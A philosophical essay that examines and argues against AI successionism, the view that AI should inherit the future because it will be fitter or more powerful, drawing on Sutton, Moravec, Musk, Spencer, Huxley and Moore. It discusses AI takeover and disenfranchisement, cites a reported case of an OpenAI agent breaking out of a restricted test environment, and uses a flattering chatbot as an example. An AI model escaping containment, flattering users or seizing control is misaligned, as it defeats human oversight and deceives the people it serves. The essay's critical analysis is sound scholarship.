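# Does being fitter or more powerful make a successor better? Evolution, moral value and the argument that AI should inherit the future

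## What "fitter", "more powerful" and "better" mean

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Some AI researchers and technologists defend it, for various reasons. One common argument starts from the forecast that advanced AI will outcompete, outthink or overpower human beings, and concludes that AI ought to inherit the future. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes the ideology as presenting the replacement of humanity as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable outcome". This description combines a forecast ("inevitable") with a judgement ("desirable"). Philosophers have long debated whether such a forecast can support such a judgement, and much of that debate predates computers.

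The forecast relies on the words "fitter" and "more powerful", and the judgement relies on "better". "Fitter" has a technical meaning in biology that differs considerably from its everyday one, an ambiguity the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley complained about. "Better" has several meanings, and people easily confuse them.

### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection in 1858 to explain how living things come to suit their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives three conditions for it, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ from one another, offspring tend to resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Darwin's example was a population of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey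 and are less likely to starve, so they raise more pups, which also have long legs. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population, though no wolf aimed at that result.

These conditions do not require flesh or genes. The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accepts that AI systems already meet them, because models differ, later versions descend from earlier ones, and the market eliminates the failures. But he adds that people choose which AI systems to build and release, which affects what "fit" machines would be like. Breeders similarly choose which dogs to mate, and most breeds have come out meek and friendly.

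The phrase "survival of the fittest" comes from the philosopher Herbert Spencer. In modern usage, a variant's fitness is the number of surviving offspring or copies we should expect it to leave, relative to its rivals, in a given environment.

The word "expect" matters because most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. A very fit animal may die in a rockfall before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. Treating fitness this way answers a worry about circularity. If the fittest were simply whichever organisms did leave the most offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. On the simplest version of the dispositional view, x is fitter than y in environment E if x is more likely than not to leave more offspring than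 y.

That formula needs repairs. Suppose each member of one line leaves two offspring every year, while each member of another leaves one in odd years and three in even years, and parents die after reproducing. Both lines average two offspring per member a year. But if each line starts with one organism, after two years the steady line has four members and the erratic line has three, so variation from year to year slows growth even when the average is the same. Philosophers still disagree about exactly how the formula should count descendants, but none of the proposed repairs includes a measure of the descendants' worth.

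*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) defines relative fitness as a property of two genetic types in a single environment, which includes the other organisms living there. Like "taller", "fit" therefore makes no definite claim without a comparison, but it also requires a specified environment.

### A worked example

Imagine a population of 100,000 simple organisms. One variant, A, makes up 1% of them, and its rival B makes up the rest. On average A leaves 1.2 copies of itself for every 1.0 that B leaves. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives the rule for what happens next:

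p(t) / q(t) = [p(0) / q(0)] × (w₁ / w₂)ᵗ

Here p is A's share of the population, q is B's share, w₁ and w₂ are their fitnesses, and t is the number of generations. The odds of A against B start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.2 every generation. After 25 generations they have grown about 95-fold, and A makes up roughly 49% of the population. After 50 generations they have grown about 9,100-fold, and A makes up roughly 99%. Given enough time, even this modest advantage would take A from almost any starting share to nearly the whole population.

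The rule depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so a variant can win the evolutionary competition while the whole population heads toward extinction. If A leaves 0.96 copies per generation and B leaves 0.80, the ratio is still 1.2 and A's share rises exactly as before, but both variants are shrinking. After 50 generations, a population that began at 100,000 has about 130 of A and one or two of B.

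If the environment in the first case changes at generation 50 so that B leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 of A's, A's share falls back to about 49% after another 25 generations and to 1% after 50. This can happen without any change in the bodies or behaviour of A's members.

The peppered moth went through such a reversal in Britain. A dark form spread during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the bark on which the moths rest by day, and has declined rapidly since 1970 as the bark has become cleaner. To find out whether birds were responsible, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a Cambridgeshire garden and recorded which ones disappeared. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. The dark moths' daily survival rate was about 91% of the pale moths' rate. The long-term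 decline suggests a disadvantage of 10 to 20% per generation. The invented figure of 1.2 to 1.0 amounts to a disadvantage of about 17%, which is within that range. For the earlier rise, J. B. S. Haldane estimated much stronger selection in favour of the dark form, at 0.332, which *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* cites for comparison.

Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, isolated the effect of colour. They pinned 500 artificial moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trees in unpolluted woodland. After 48 hours, an estimated 64% of the pale moths and 43% of the dark ones had survived. On bare, sooty bark, the dark form would probably do better. It would be strange to call dark moths better in 1880 and worse in 1980, unless "better" only meant harder for birds to see.

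The rule's only inputs are the starting shares, the two fitnesses and the number of generations, so whether A or B is happy, kind or conscious doesn't enter the calculation. LibreTexts applies the same mathematics to a virus in a macaque under drug treatment, where a resistant mutant went from undetectable in week 13 to the entire viral population by week 20. The same arithmetic would apply to rival monastic orders or rival AI models.

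### Power, intelligence and complexity

People who predict that AI will "win" often mean something other than fitness, perhaps power. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on, so force, wealth and charm would all count. Writers on AI tend to use a broader notion. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales treats power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money. Both notions include the ability to get one's way, including against resistance.

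Or they may mean intelligence, the ability to work out how to reach one's goals in a wide range of situations, or complexity, which is how many different parts a thing has and how intricately they fit together. These qualities and evolutionary success can easily occur without each other, but they have often gone together in human history, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse.

Bacteria are very fit but have no intelligence. Fink and Manhart describe a long-running experiment in which researchers have bred the gut bacterium *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations and measured the descendants' fitness by making them compete with their ancestor. The descendants can be fitter than the ancestor without being more intelligent. They also have no power in Weber's sense, because a bacterium has no will to carry out. By contrast, a dictator can have power over millions and no offspring.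 Socrates was probably often the most intelligent man present, but he lacked the power to get his way with an Athenian jury. He may still have been, in a remark that LibreTexts quotes, "very successful in the evolutionary sense of leaving numerous offspring".

Something can also be intelligent without being fit. The online essay *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* gives the hypothetical example of "Ants 2.0", which have the bodies of ants and the intellect of pigeons but lack the instincts to dig nests, lay scent trails to food, sting predators and tend their brood. They would be far more intelligent than ordinary ants but would soon die out. The essay's suggestion that AI probably resembles these ants is speculative, but the example does show that intelligence and fitness are distinct. Similarly, a company might delete its most intelligent model because it costs too much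 to run, and make a million copies of a cheaper, less intelligent one.

Complexity doesn't guarantee the rest either. An orchid is far more complex than a bacterium, but if its only pollinator has died out and it has no other way to reproduce, its fitness is zero.

The difference between intelligence and aims also matters, particularly for machines. Boudry points out that two equally intelligent systems could have entirely different aims, or none. Even if we knew that a successor would be brilliant, we wouldn't yet know what it would do with the world.

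### Four senses of "better"

The claim that an AI successor would be better than humanity could mean that the future as a whole would contain more *intrinsic value*. Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake and not merely for what it leads to. Happiness is the standard example, and it is usually contrasted with money, which is good only for what it can buy. Philosophers disagree about what else has intrinsic value, with candidates including knowledge, beauty and friendship.

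The claim could instead be about the successors' moral status. A being has *moral status* if its interests or claims count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, whereas kicking a stone wrongs at most the stone's owner. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees, so that one being's claims could outweigh another's similar claims.

An agent can also be *morally good* in character, meaning honest, fair or kind in its actions and motives. A newborn baby has moral status but not this kind of goodness, because it cannot yet make choices.

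Finally, "better" can mean more entitled to rule. *Legitimate authority* is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to make others obey. A vain and mediocre minister who won a fair election has some claim to it, but her wiser neighbour who never stood for office and a gunman whom everybody obeys have none.

A successor could do well on one of these and badly on another. An AI system that always treated others fairly but felt nothing might behave better than most people. Yet if moral status depends on the capacity to feel, as many philosophers believe, nobody could wrong that system by switching it off. A system that lived in intense joy but was indifferent to everyone else would add intrinsic value to the world and very likely have moral status, but it would be a poor choice of governor.

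"Moral worth" is a convenient term for intrinsic value, moral status and moral goodness together. Immanuel Kant used it more narrowly, for actions done from duty. In his example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change because honesty is good for trade does the right thing, but the act has no moral worth. People who ask about the worth of humans and machines do not mean worth in Kant's sense.

### Successors, handover and replacement

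A successor is whatever comes to occupy the position humans hold now, in which their decisions largely steer civilisation and their lives make up a large part of what matters in it. AI could take over those decisions without ending human lives.

In a *handover*, humans survive but pass the direction of the future to AI. They give up control, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They also stress that control exists at different levels. After a handover, people might still decide what to eat and whom to marry, and succeed in both, but they could no longer choose a course for civilisation and expect civilisation to follow it. Bales calls this condition "disenfranchisement" and distinguishes it from "incapacitation", in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives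 of their own. His paper concerns AI systems that seize power, but a society could also reach disenfranchisement by consent, or by delegating one decision after another until few were left.

In a *replacement*, AI takes humanity's place and humans cease to exist. Replacement also disenfranchises humans, but they can be disenfranchised without being replaced. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* makes the same distinction. It reserves "AI successionism" for the view that it is acceptable for AI to destroy human civilisation, and treats accepting AI dominance without extinction as a weaker version.

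Handover and replacement are possible events, and two labels from the 2026 debate describe views about them. *Control successionism* is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Its mild forms are hardly alarming. For example, AI might make possible institutions that are harder to corrupt than any made up of human officials. The strong form is that humans should not choose even the course of their own lives. *Experiential successionism*, which concerns who exists to have experiences, is the view that a universe with AI minds and no humans or other organic life could still have moral worth, and could even be better than a human future.

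A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want wise machines to govern because human lives matter so much. Someone else might think that artificial minds could one day contain all the value that human minds do, and still insist that humans have the right to decide whether to create them. The two views also use different senses of "better". Control successionism depends on a claim about who is entitled to rule, or at least about whose rule would turn out best, while experiential successionism depends on a claim about intrinsic value. To conclude that replacing humans would be permissible, a defender of experiential successionism must also explain what happens to the moral status of the people already here.

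## The argument that AI should inherit the future, step by step

Probably the best-known recent case for welcoming AI successors comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest thing to a Nobel Prize. He explained his position in September 2025 in a podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. Succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, he told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, and he gave four steps to show it:

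1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people have no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond any human's.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

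### What follows from the four steps

Sutton's first step is that no single body can decide for everyone. This is meant to rule out a halt, since such a body might forbid superintelligence or keep it under guard. In the second and third steps he argues that superintelligence will be built, and in the fourth that it will gain power.

The fourth step is more plausible on Sutton's understanding of intelligence than on the everyday one. Earlier in the interview he endorses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, so something extremely good at achieving goals would tend to acquire them. But McCarthy's definition covers only the computational part of that ability, which also depends on things like a body, allies, legal rights or an army. Socrates, for example,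 was highly intelligent but had little power. Sutton could reply that a large enough advantage in intelligence would let a machine acquire everything else. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about how particular machines would behave in particular societies, and it is much less certain than "inevitable" suggests.

Even if all four steps hold, the forecast is very broad. Succession could mean humans with brain implants continuing to run civilisation, a comfortable handover, or a violent replacement. Sutton acknowledges that the possibilities include "less good outcomes, bad outcomes". This breadth makes the forecast easier to believe, but it also means that succession could be inevitable without any one of these futures being inevitable.

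### Where the pride comes from

Sutton encourages people to "think positively" about his forecast for two reasons. The first is that human beings have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. For the second, he asks his listeners to set aside their human point of view and take that of the universe, whose history he divides into "four great stages": dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings.

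The last stage matters to Sutton because design differs from replication. Parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Engineers who understood how it works could change it at will, and the AIs they designed could design others, until replication played no part. Sutton says "I think we should be proud" of bringing this about.

This is a further claim, because someone could accept all four steps and still, without contradiction, regard the arrival of designed beings as the worst thing ever to happen. Patel goes part of the way towards that position. He tells Sutton that he agrees with the four steps and their implication, but he objects to the comfort Sutton draws from thinking of AIs as our offspring. He points out that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He also thinks a general openness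 to change is not enough, since a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was on offer.

Sutton answers that the present is "pretty bad", that most people have little say over nuclear weapons or nation states anyway, and that humans should avoid feeling entitled because they were here first. These points have some force against complacency about human rule. They suggest that a successor would not have to be as good to improve on us, but they give no reason to think that any given successor would be good enough.

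The four stages don't supply that reason either. A transition can be both enormous and terrible, and putting stages in chronological order doesn't rank them by value. If Patel's description of advanced AIs as "entities we don't fully understand" is true of the ones we actually get, they would also lack the kind of design that was supposed to set the fourth stage apart from the third.

Sutton wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he says that whether to regard AIs as our children or to recoil from them is "our choice", so it would be unfair to read him as saying that the strong should take what they can. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a session at a 2023 Toronto conference where he discussed the same ideas. He argued that people should not resist the rise of AI, and that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. But he exempted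 systems such as self-driving vehicles from his proposal to let AIs choose their own goals, and he said his aim was to find approaches that avoid dominance.

However, Sutton gives a shorter version in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles. It says that we can see AI as an inevitable stage in the history of the universe, "in which case" we should welcome it bravely and with pride. Only the phrase "in which case" connects the forecast to the verdict, so a reader could easily think that the inevitability was the reason for the pride.

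### Moravec's descendants and Musk's bootloader

People predicted that machines would succeed us, and took pride in the prospect, long before the current AI boom. In September 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec contributed *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1987) to a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. "This is the end," he wrote that year, in a passage that *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes at the start of a history of such ideas. Moravec expected machines to become "something transcending everything we know, in whom we can take pride" when they called themselves our descendants.

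His book of the following year, *Mind Children*, explains how the takeover would work. Genes once carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. Humans added culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers, and machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argues, culture will no longer need human bodies, and our DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition". His later essay, *After Life*, describes culture breaking free of its "limiting Darwinian roots", with our descendants designing still smarter progeny.

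Moravec forecasts that one way of passing things on will outcompete another, which is a claim about fitness. His pride in the machines comes from parenthood, since we made them and they carry on what we began. Whether that is a good reason for pride depends on what they are like, as it does with children, and the fact that they outcompete us doesn't settle it. Moravec himself writes that the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and a usurper normally takes a throne without a right to it. He ends by saying that evolution is blind, but that humans have acquired partial sight and can, if they choose, use it to guide the process, which fits badly with the idea that the outcome is inevitable.

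Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and its AI business, has made much the same forecast about AI for years but has come to view it more favourably. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately looking increasingly probable. Arena's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer for its main program and then has nothing left to do. In April 2025 Musk repeated the forecast without the "hope" or the "unfortunately". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), by October 2026 he was presenting the role as a possible success if it meant that superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still warned about the risks.

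Musk is still not a straightforward successionist. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine's podcast on 1 December 2026, he predicted that digital intelligence would vastly exceed human intelligence but declined to reduce humanity to a boot program, according to *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng. He argued that humans are civilisation's safety net because they have a record of surviving on Earth, while nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. He said there was a more than zero chance that superintelligence would destroy all or nearly all of humanity. Another Chinese site, Huxiu, reports in *Musk's Latest Interview* (2026) that he accepted that humans may be the boot program but still sided with "team human".

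Over twelve years, Musk has made roughly the same prediction first with regret, then with something close to neutrality, then with qualified approval. He may have had good reasons for each change, but they must have come from something other than the prediction, because he had been making it from the start.

### The missing premise

With the forecast and the verdict in one list, the argument looks like this:

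1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.
5. So AI, or humans augmented by AI, will take over humanity's present position (from 1 to 4).
6. *Missing bridge premise:* whatever is going to take over humanity's position in this way ought to have it.
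7. So AI ought to inherit the future (from 5 and 6).

Sutton doesn't explicitly assert line 7, but people who use his forecast as a reason to stand aside need it. It doesn't follow from the first five lines, which could all be true even if AI succession were a disaster. A bridge premise is one that would connect "AI will win" to "AI ought to inherit". Leaving out a premise isn't a serious fault in itself, since everyday arguments do it all the time ("it's raining, so take an umbrella"), but it matters when the premise looks doubtful once stated.

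Line 6 as it stands is only a placeholder, and an advocate would have to say why it is true. There are six main candidates:

1. "Better" just means "fitter", so a winner is better by definition.
2. The facts of evolution give us duties, including a duty to make way for whatever evolution favours.
3. Winning is evidence of being good, even if it isn't the same thing.
4. Evolution, or the universe, has a direction that we ought to serve, as supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological growth, tend to believe.
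5. Superior power or competence gives a right to rule.
6. Beings with greater abilities have higher moral status, so their claims come before ours.

Some advocates need none of these. Daniel Faggella and the philosopher Derek Shiller, for example, argue from what successors might be like or what lives they might lead. It would make little difference to their arguments whether the successors won the future in a contest or were given it.

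### Does being inevitable make succession good?

Line 5 already contains a seventh candidate. Perhaps AI ought to inherit the future simply because it will, and no one can prevent it.

The related principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, which philosophers usually call "ought implies can", is sound. In a few billion years the Sun will swell and make the Earth uninhabitable. If humans really can't prevent that, they have no duty to prevent it and are not to blame for failing to. It doesn't follow that the Earth's destruction is good, that we ought to help it along, or that burning the planet this century would be acceptable because it will burn eventually. The principle removes a duty to prevent the outcome, but showing that we have a duty to assist it, or a reason to celebrate it, takes a separate argument.

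Suppose a slow succession with people's consent would leave the world 10 points worse than it is now, while a violent one next decade would leave it 100 points worse. If these are the only two possible futures, succession is both inevitable and bad. People should then stop comparing their options with a future without succession, but they should still care a great deal about the 90-point difference between the two that remain.

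It could therefore be worth fighting over when and how a succession happens, and on what terms, even if it weren't worth fighting over whether it happens. Sutton wants the change to be voluntary, which is a little hard to reconcile with his forecast. If people can refuse, succession isn't inevitable, and if they can't, it is hard to see how it is voluntary. He might mean that each person should be free to stay unaugmented and live as they like while control of civilisation as a whole passes to others. That position is coherent, but it gives individuals no choice about the handover itself.

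A defender might say that Sutton's abstract only gives advice about the attitude we should take to something that is coming anyway. That advice is sensible about courage, which people need for bad things they can't avoid. Pride in something inevitable can make sense too, but only if the thing is worth having. Newton could be proud of inventing the calculus, even though Leibniz would have given it to the world without him, because the calculus was worth having. Nobody would be proud of starting an epidemic just because somebody else was bound to start it later.

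There is also a prudential version of the argument, which doesn't rely on sentiment and is harder to dismiss. If people can't stop AI from taking over, they might do better to cooperate early, while they can still get decent terms, than to resist. That would be a reason to negotiate, but it wouldn't show that AI deserves to inherit the future. Surrendering early probably wouldn't help either, because humanity's bargaining position is presumably strongest before superintelligence exists, when people can still decline to build it.

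### Could people agree to stop?

All of this assumes that succession can't be prevented. Whether that's true depends heavily on Sutton's first step. It is easy to confuse two meanings of "nobody can stop it", that no single person, company or country could stop AI development by acting alone, and that all of them together couldn't.

The first is very likely true. In October 2026 Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that no individual could halt the AI race, so it made more sense to join in and try to steer it, according to Huxiu's translation of the conversation (2026). But the race may be like a bank run. Each depositor is right to think that leaving her own money in the bank won't save it, and each may be sensible to withdraw. The bank fails because everybody reasons this way, and it would have survived if they had all left their money in. Wright notes that companies commonly justify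 building dangerous systems by saying that an adversary will otherwise build them first, and thinks this assumes that superintelligence is inevitable. If enough developers act on that assumption, they could make it true. Each developer might have no duty to stop alone but still have a duty to help arrange for everyone to stop.

Such an arrangement wouldn't require a unified human point of view, because rivals can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed about most things, both signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case, because those chemicals had tolerable substitutes and no country expected to use them to win a war or run its economy.

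Some of the companies in the race are now asking for an agreement. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under the plan, as Constantin describes it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported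 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

This is fairly weak evidence that the matter isn't closed. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI also reports that it suspended work on its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of a restricted test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a leading company can stop for a while, but doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage, roughly as one would expect from Sutton's first step. Governments may be a bigger obstacle. Wright reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that same month, Altman and Musk endorsed the idea, but President Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy"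 to benefit China.

Sutton could concede that an agreement is possible and still expect it to fail in the end, because a single lapse in any year may be enough to end a ban. If the chance of a lapse were 1% a year, the ban would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. On those assumptions, "inevitable over time" is a fair description.

The result depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk instead starts at 1% a year and shrinks by a twentieth each year, as inspectors improve and governments get used to the rules, the chance that the ban never lapses is about 82%. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, and the risk might well rise, since the technology gets cheaper every year. But even with a constant 1% annual risk, the ban would last a hundred years on average, and people could use that time to decide what sort of successors,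 if any, they were willing to have.

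## Does "better" simply mean "fitter"?

The simplest premise linking fitness to value would define "better" as "fitter". An AI that outcompetes humanity would then be better than humanity by definition, without any further argument about happiness, kindness or rights. Hardly anyone defends this definition explicitly. More often, people rely on it without stating it, when they move from "the machines will win" to "the machines are superior" and then treat "superior" as praise.

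Critics usually attribute the definition of "better" as "fitter" to Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest". He said something close to it, but he also said things that count strongly against it.

### What Spencer said

Spencer introduced the phrase "survival of the fittest" in October 1864, in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, as another way of saying "natural selection". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Alfred Russel Wallace crossed out "natural selection" in his copy of *On the Origin of Species* and pencilled in Spencer's words, and in July 1866 he urged Darwin to make the same change. Wallace worried that "selection" suggested somebody doing the selecting. But "fittest" was also misleading. In a letter of October 1890, which Carr (2020) reproduces in *Huxley bites Spencer*, T. H. Huxley complained that the new phrase "has done much harm" because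 many people take "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest".

Spencer had warned against that reading eighteen years earlier, in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* (1872). The theologian James Martineau had attacked the theory of evolution in a magazine article, describing its law as the "survivorship of the better". Spencer replied that evolutionists did not use that phrase. He argued that whatever suits the conditions survives, and that "very often that which, humanly speaking, is inferiority, causes the survival".

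Spencer reasoned that size, strength, activity and intelligence generally reduce an animal's fertility, so a species that can live without them gains by losing them and breeding faster. Many parasites, for example, descend from more complex, free-living animals. A tapeworm has no mouth or gut, but it produces enormous numbers of eggs. Spencer believed that there were more species of parasite than of all other animals put together, and he said that he chose the word "fittest" because "better" would not cover them. His count may be too high, but even one kind of tapeworm shows that a species can become fitter without becoming better.

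Seven years later, Spencer (1879) reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. *Good and Bad Conduct*, a chapter of *The Data of Ethics*, starts from everyday objects. A good knife cuts and a good umbrella keeps off the rain, so "good" seems to mean well adapted to an end. He thinks the word works the same way for conduct, which serves three ends: keeping oneself alive, raising one's offspring, and helping other people to live fully, or at least not hindering them. As conduct evolves, it achieves these ends more completely. He concludes that what we call good conduct is "the relatively more evolved conduct", and that the best conduct achieves all three at once.

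"More evolved" in this sense is different from "fitter". A tapeworm is very fit, but it lives by damaging another animal, so its conduct ranks low on Spencer's scale.

The inference from knives to morals is also weak. "Good" in "a good knife" means good at something, and one can be good at something terrible. Fitness is being good at leaving surviving copies, so the fitter variant is better in that narrow sense. A computer virus that infects more machines than its rivals is a better virus, but it does more harm. Spencer partly recognises this when he remarks that a man can be good at business and still treat his dependants harshly.

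Spencer then argues that we can call life-preserving conduct good only if we assume that life is worth living. He thinks optimists and pessimists agree that this depends on whether life brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling". If life contained more misery than pleasure, conduct that prolonged it would be bad, however evolved that conduct was. He concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

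On that view, machines that filled the galaxy but felt nothing would add nothing good to it by existing, and machines that suffered would make the universe worse the further they spread. So even Spencer, whom people often blame for confusing success with merit, would have to know what the successful machines feel before judging them better.

### Huxley's lichens

Huxley set out his complaint at length in *Evolution and Ethics*, his 1893 Romanes Lecture at Oxford. He said that "fittest" suggests "best", and that about "best" "there hangs a moral flavour". But he pointed out that which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If our hemisphere cooled again, the fittest in the plant kingdom might be only lichens, diatoms (single-celled algae) and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it grew hotter, the fittest in the Thames valley might be only the inhabitants of a tropical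 jungle.

As with the peppered moths, the definition would make the lichens better than the oaks merely because their surroundings had changed. Machines make this problem worse because they could change the surroundings themselves. Computers don't breathe, so an AI that stripped the oxygen from the atmosphere would become much fitter than human beings without improving in any respect. Under the definition, it would have made itself morally better than we are by suffocating us.

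Huxley accepted that the moral sentiments had probably evolved. But he pointed out that the immoral ones had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Knowing how both evolved gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other.

He also made the bolder claim that morality runs directly against the course of nature, which he called "the cosmic process". The struggle for existence rewards self-assertion, he argued, while morality demands self-restraint and tries to fit "as many as possible to survive". Ethical progress would then depend on combating the cosmic process. His critics attacked this part of the lecture with some success, but the point about the lichens doesn't depend on it.

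### Moore's charge against Spencer

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called this kind of mistake the *naturalistic fallacy*, which means identifying "good" with some other property that good things may also have. In the first chapter, he compares "good" with "yellow". Physicists can tell us which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word, and people recognised yellow long before anyone discovered them. Similarly, everything good might turn out to be pleasant, or highly evolved, without "good" meaning either.

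Philosophers have since used "naturalistic fallacy" for several different ideas. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* distinguishes three claims: that we can define moral concepts in non-moral terms, that moral properties are identical with non-moral ones, and that we can derive an "ought" from an "is". The third is really David Hume's topic. Moore did not clearly separate concepts from properties, which later caused trouble for his argument.

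Moore's main example of the naturalistic fallacy in evolutionary ethics is Spencer. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore (1903) quotes Spencer's claim that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore objects that Spencer had shown only that such conduct is more evolved. Spencer needed a separate argument that it is also better, and he seems not to have noticed that he hadn't given one.

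Moore admits that Spencer's language is "extremely loose", that we can't take "better means more evolved" as Spencer's definite view, and that the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would have been a clearer example. He thinks Spencer's main view was probably that pleasure is the only good and that evolution is a guide to getting it.

Even so, Moore thinks Spencer wavers on whether only pleasure matters. Spencer treats more life as better than less, provided that life is pleasant on balance. Suppose that one world has a thousand people who each enjoy 90 units of pleasure, and another has ten thousand who each enjoy 5. The first world has 90,000 units in total and the second has 50,000. Someone who believed that only pleasure mattered would choose the first, but Spencer's view favours the second because it has more life and that life is still pleasant. Moore suspects that Spencer still valued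 quantity of life, or degree of evolution, for its own sake.

In the chapter, Moore describes how people came to see evolution as a climb from lower to higher. They noticed that human beings, whom they called higher, had survived, and they supposed that "higher races" like their own tended to outlast everyone else, including the indigenous peoples of North America. "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us," Moore adds, surely with irony. Darwin's theory doesn't support calling the survivors "higher", and it would explain equally well how a species that we think far lower than ourselves might outlive us. Moore writes that "survival of the fittest" means only "the survival of the fittest to survive". Autonomous weapons may one day be able to kill us more easily than we can destroy them, but that would be equally poor evidence that they were better than us.

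Moore allows that evolution can bear on ethics in more modest ways. One can hold without fallacy that evolution has on the whole brought improvement, or that being more evolved is a reliable sign of being better. But we could only check such claims if we already knew what was good, so they can't replace an account of goodness. We might also learn from evolution which aims are achievable and by what means. He rejects the idea that we should go where evolution is going "simply because it is the direction of evolution".

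### The open-question argument

Moore's test for a proposed definition is now known as the open-question argument. He applies it to the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". Even if we know that we desire to desire something, we can still ask whether it is good, and that is a different question from whether we desire to desire it.

Applied to fitness, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that "better" means "fitter".
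2. Then anyone who understood both words, and knew that a certain AI was fitter than its rivals, could not sensibly wonder whether it was better. It would be like knowing that Tom is a bachelor and wondering whether he is unmarried.
3. But people can sensibly wonder about this. "This AI is fitter, but is it better?" is a real question, and either answer would tell us something new.
4. So "better" does not mean "fitter".

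For example, suppose one chatbot flatters its users and another tells them the truth. Customers prefer the flatterer, so its maker runs a million copies of it and retires the honest one. The flatterer is fitter in this market. A customer who then asks whether it is better has not misunderstood the word "fitter", and we couldn't answer her by counting copies.

In the 1930s, W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who accepted much of Moore's approach, also distinguished what the word "right" means from what makes an act right, in *Naturalistic Definitions of 'Right'*. Writers on evolution tended to collect acts that people call right, find that they were all comparatively evolved, and claim to have found the meaning of "right". But Ross thought that "more evolved" means roughly "later in time and more complex", and that nobody who calls an act right means that.

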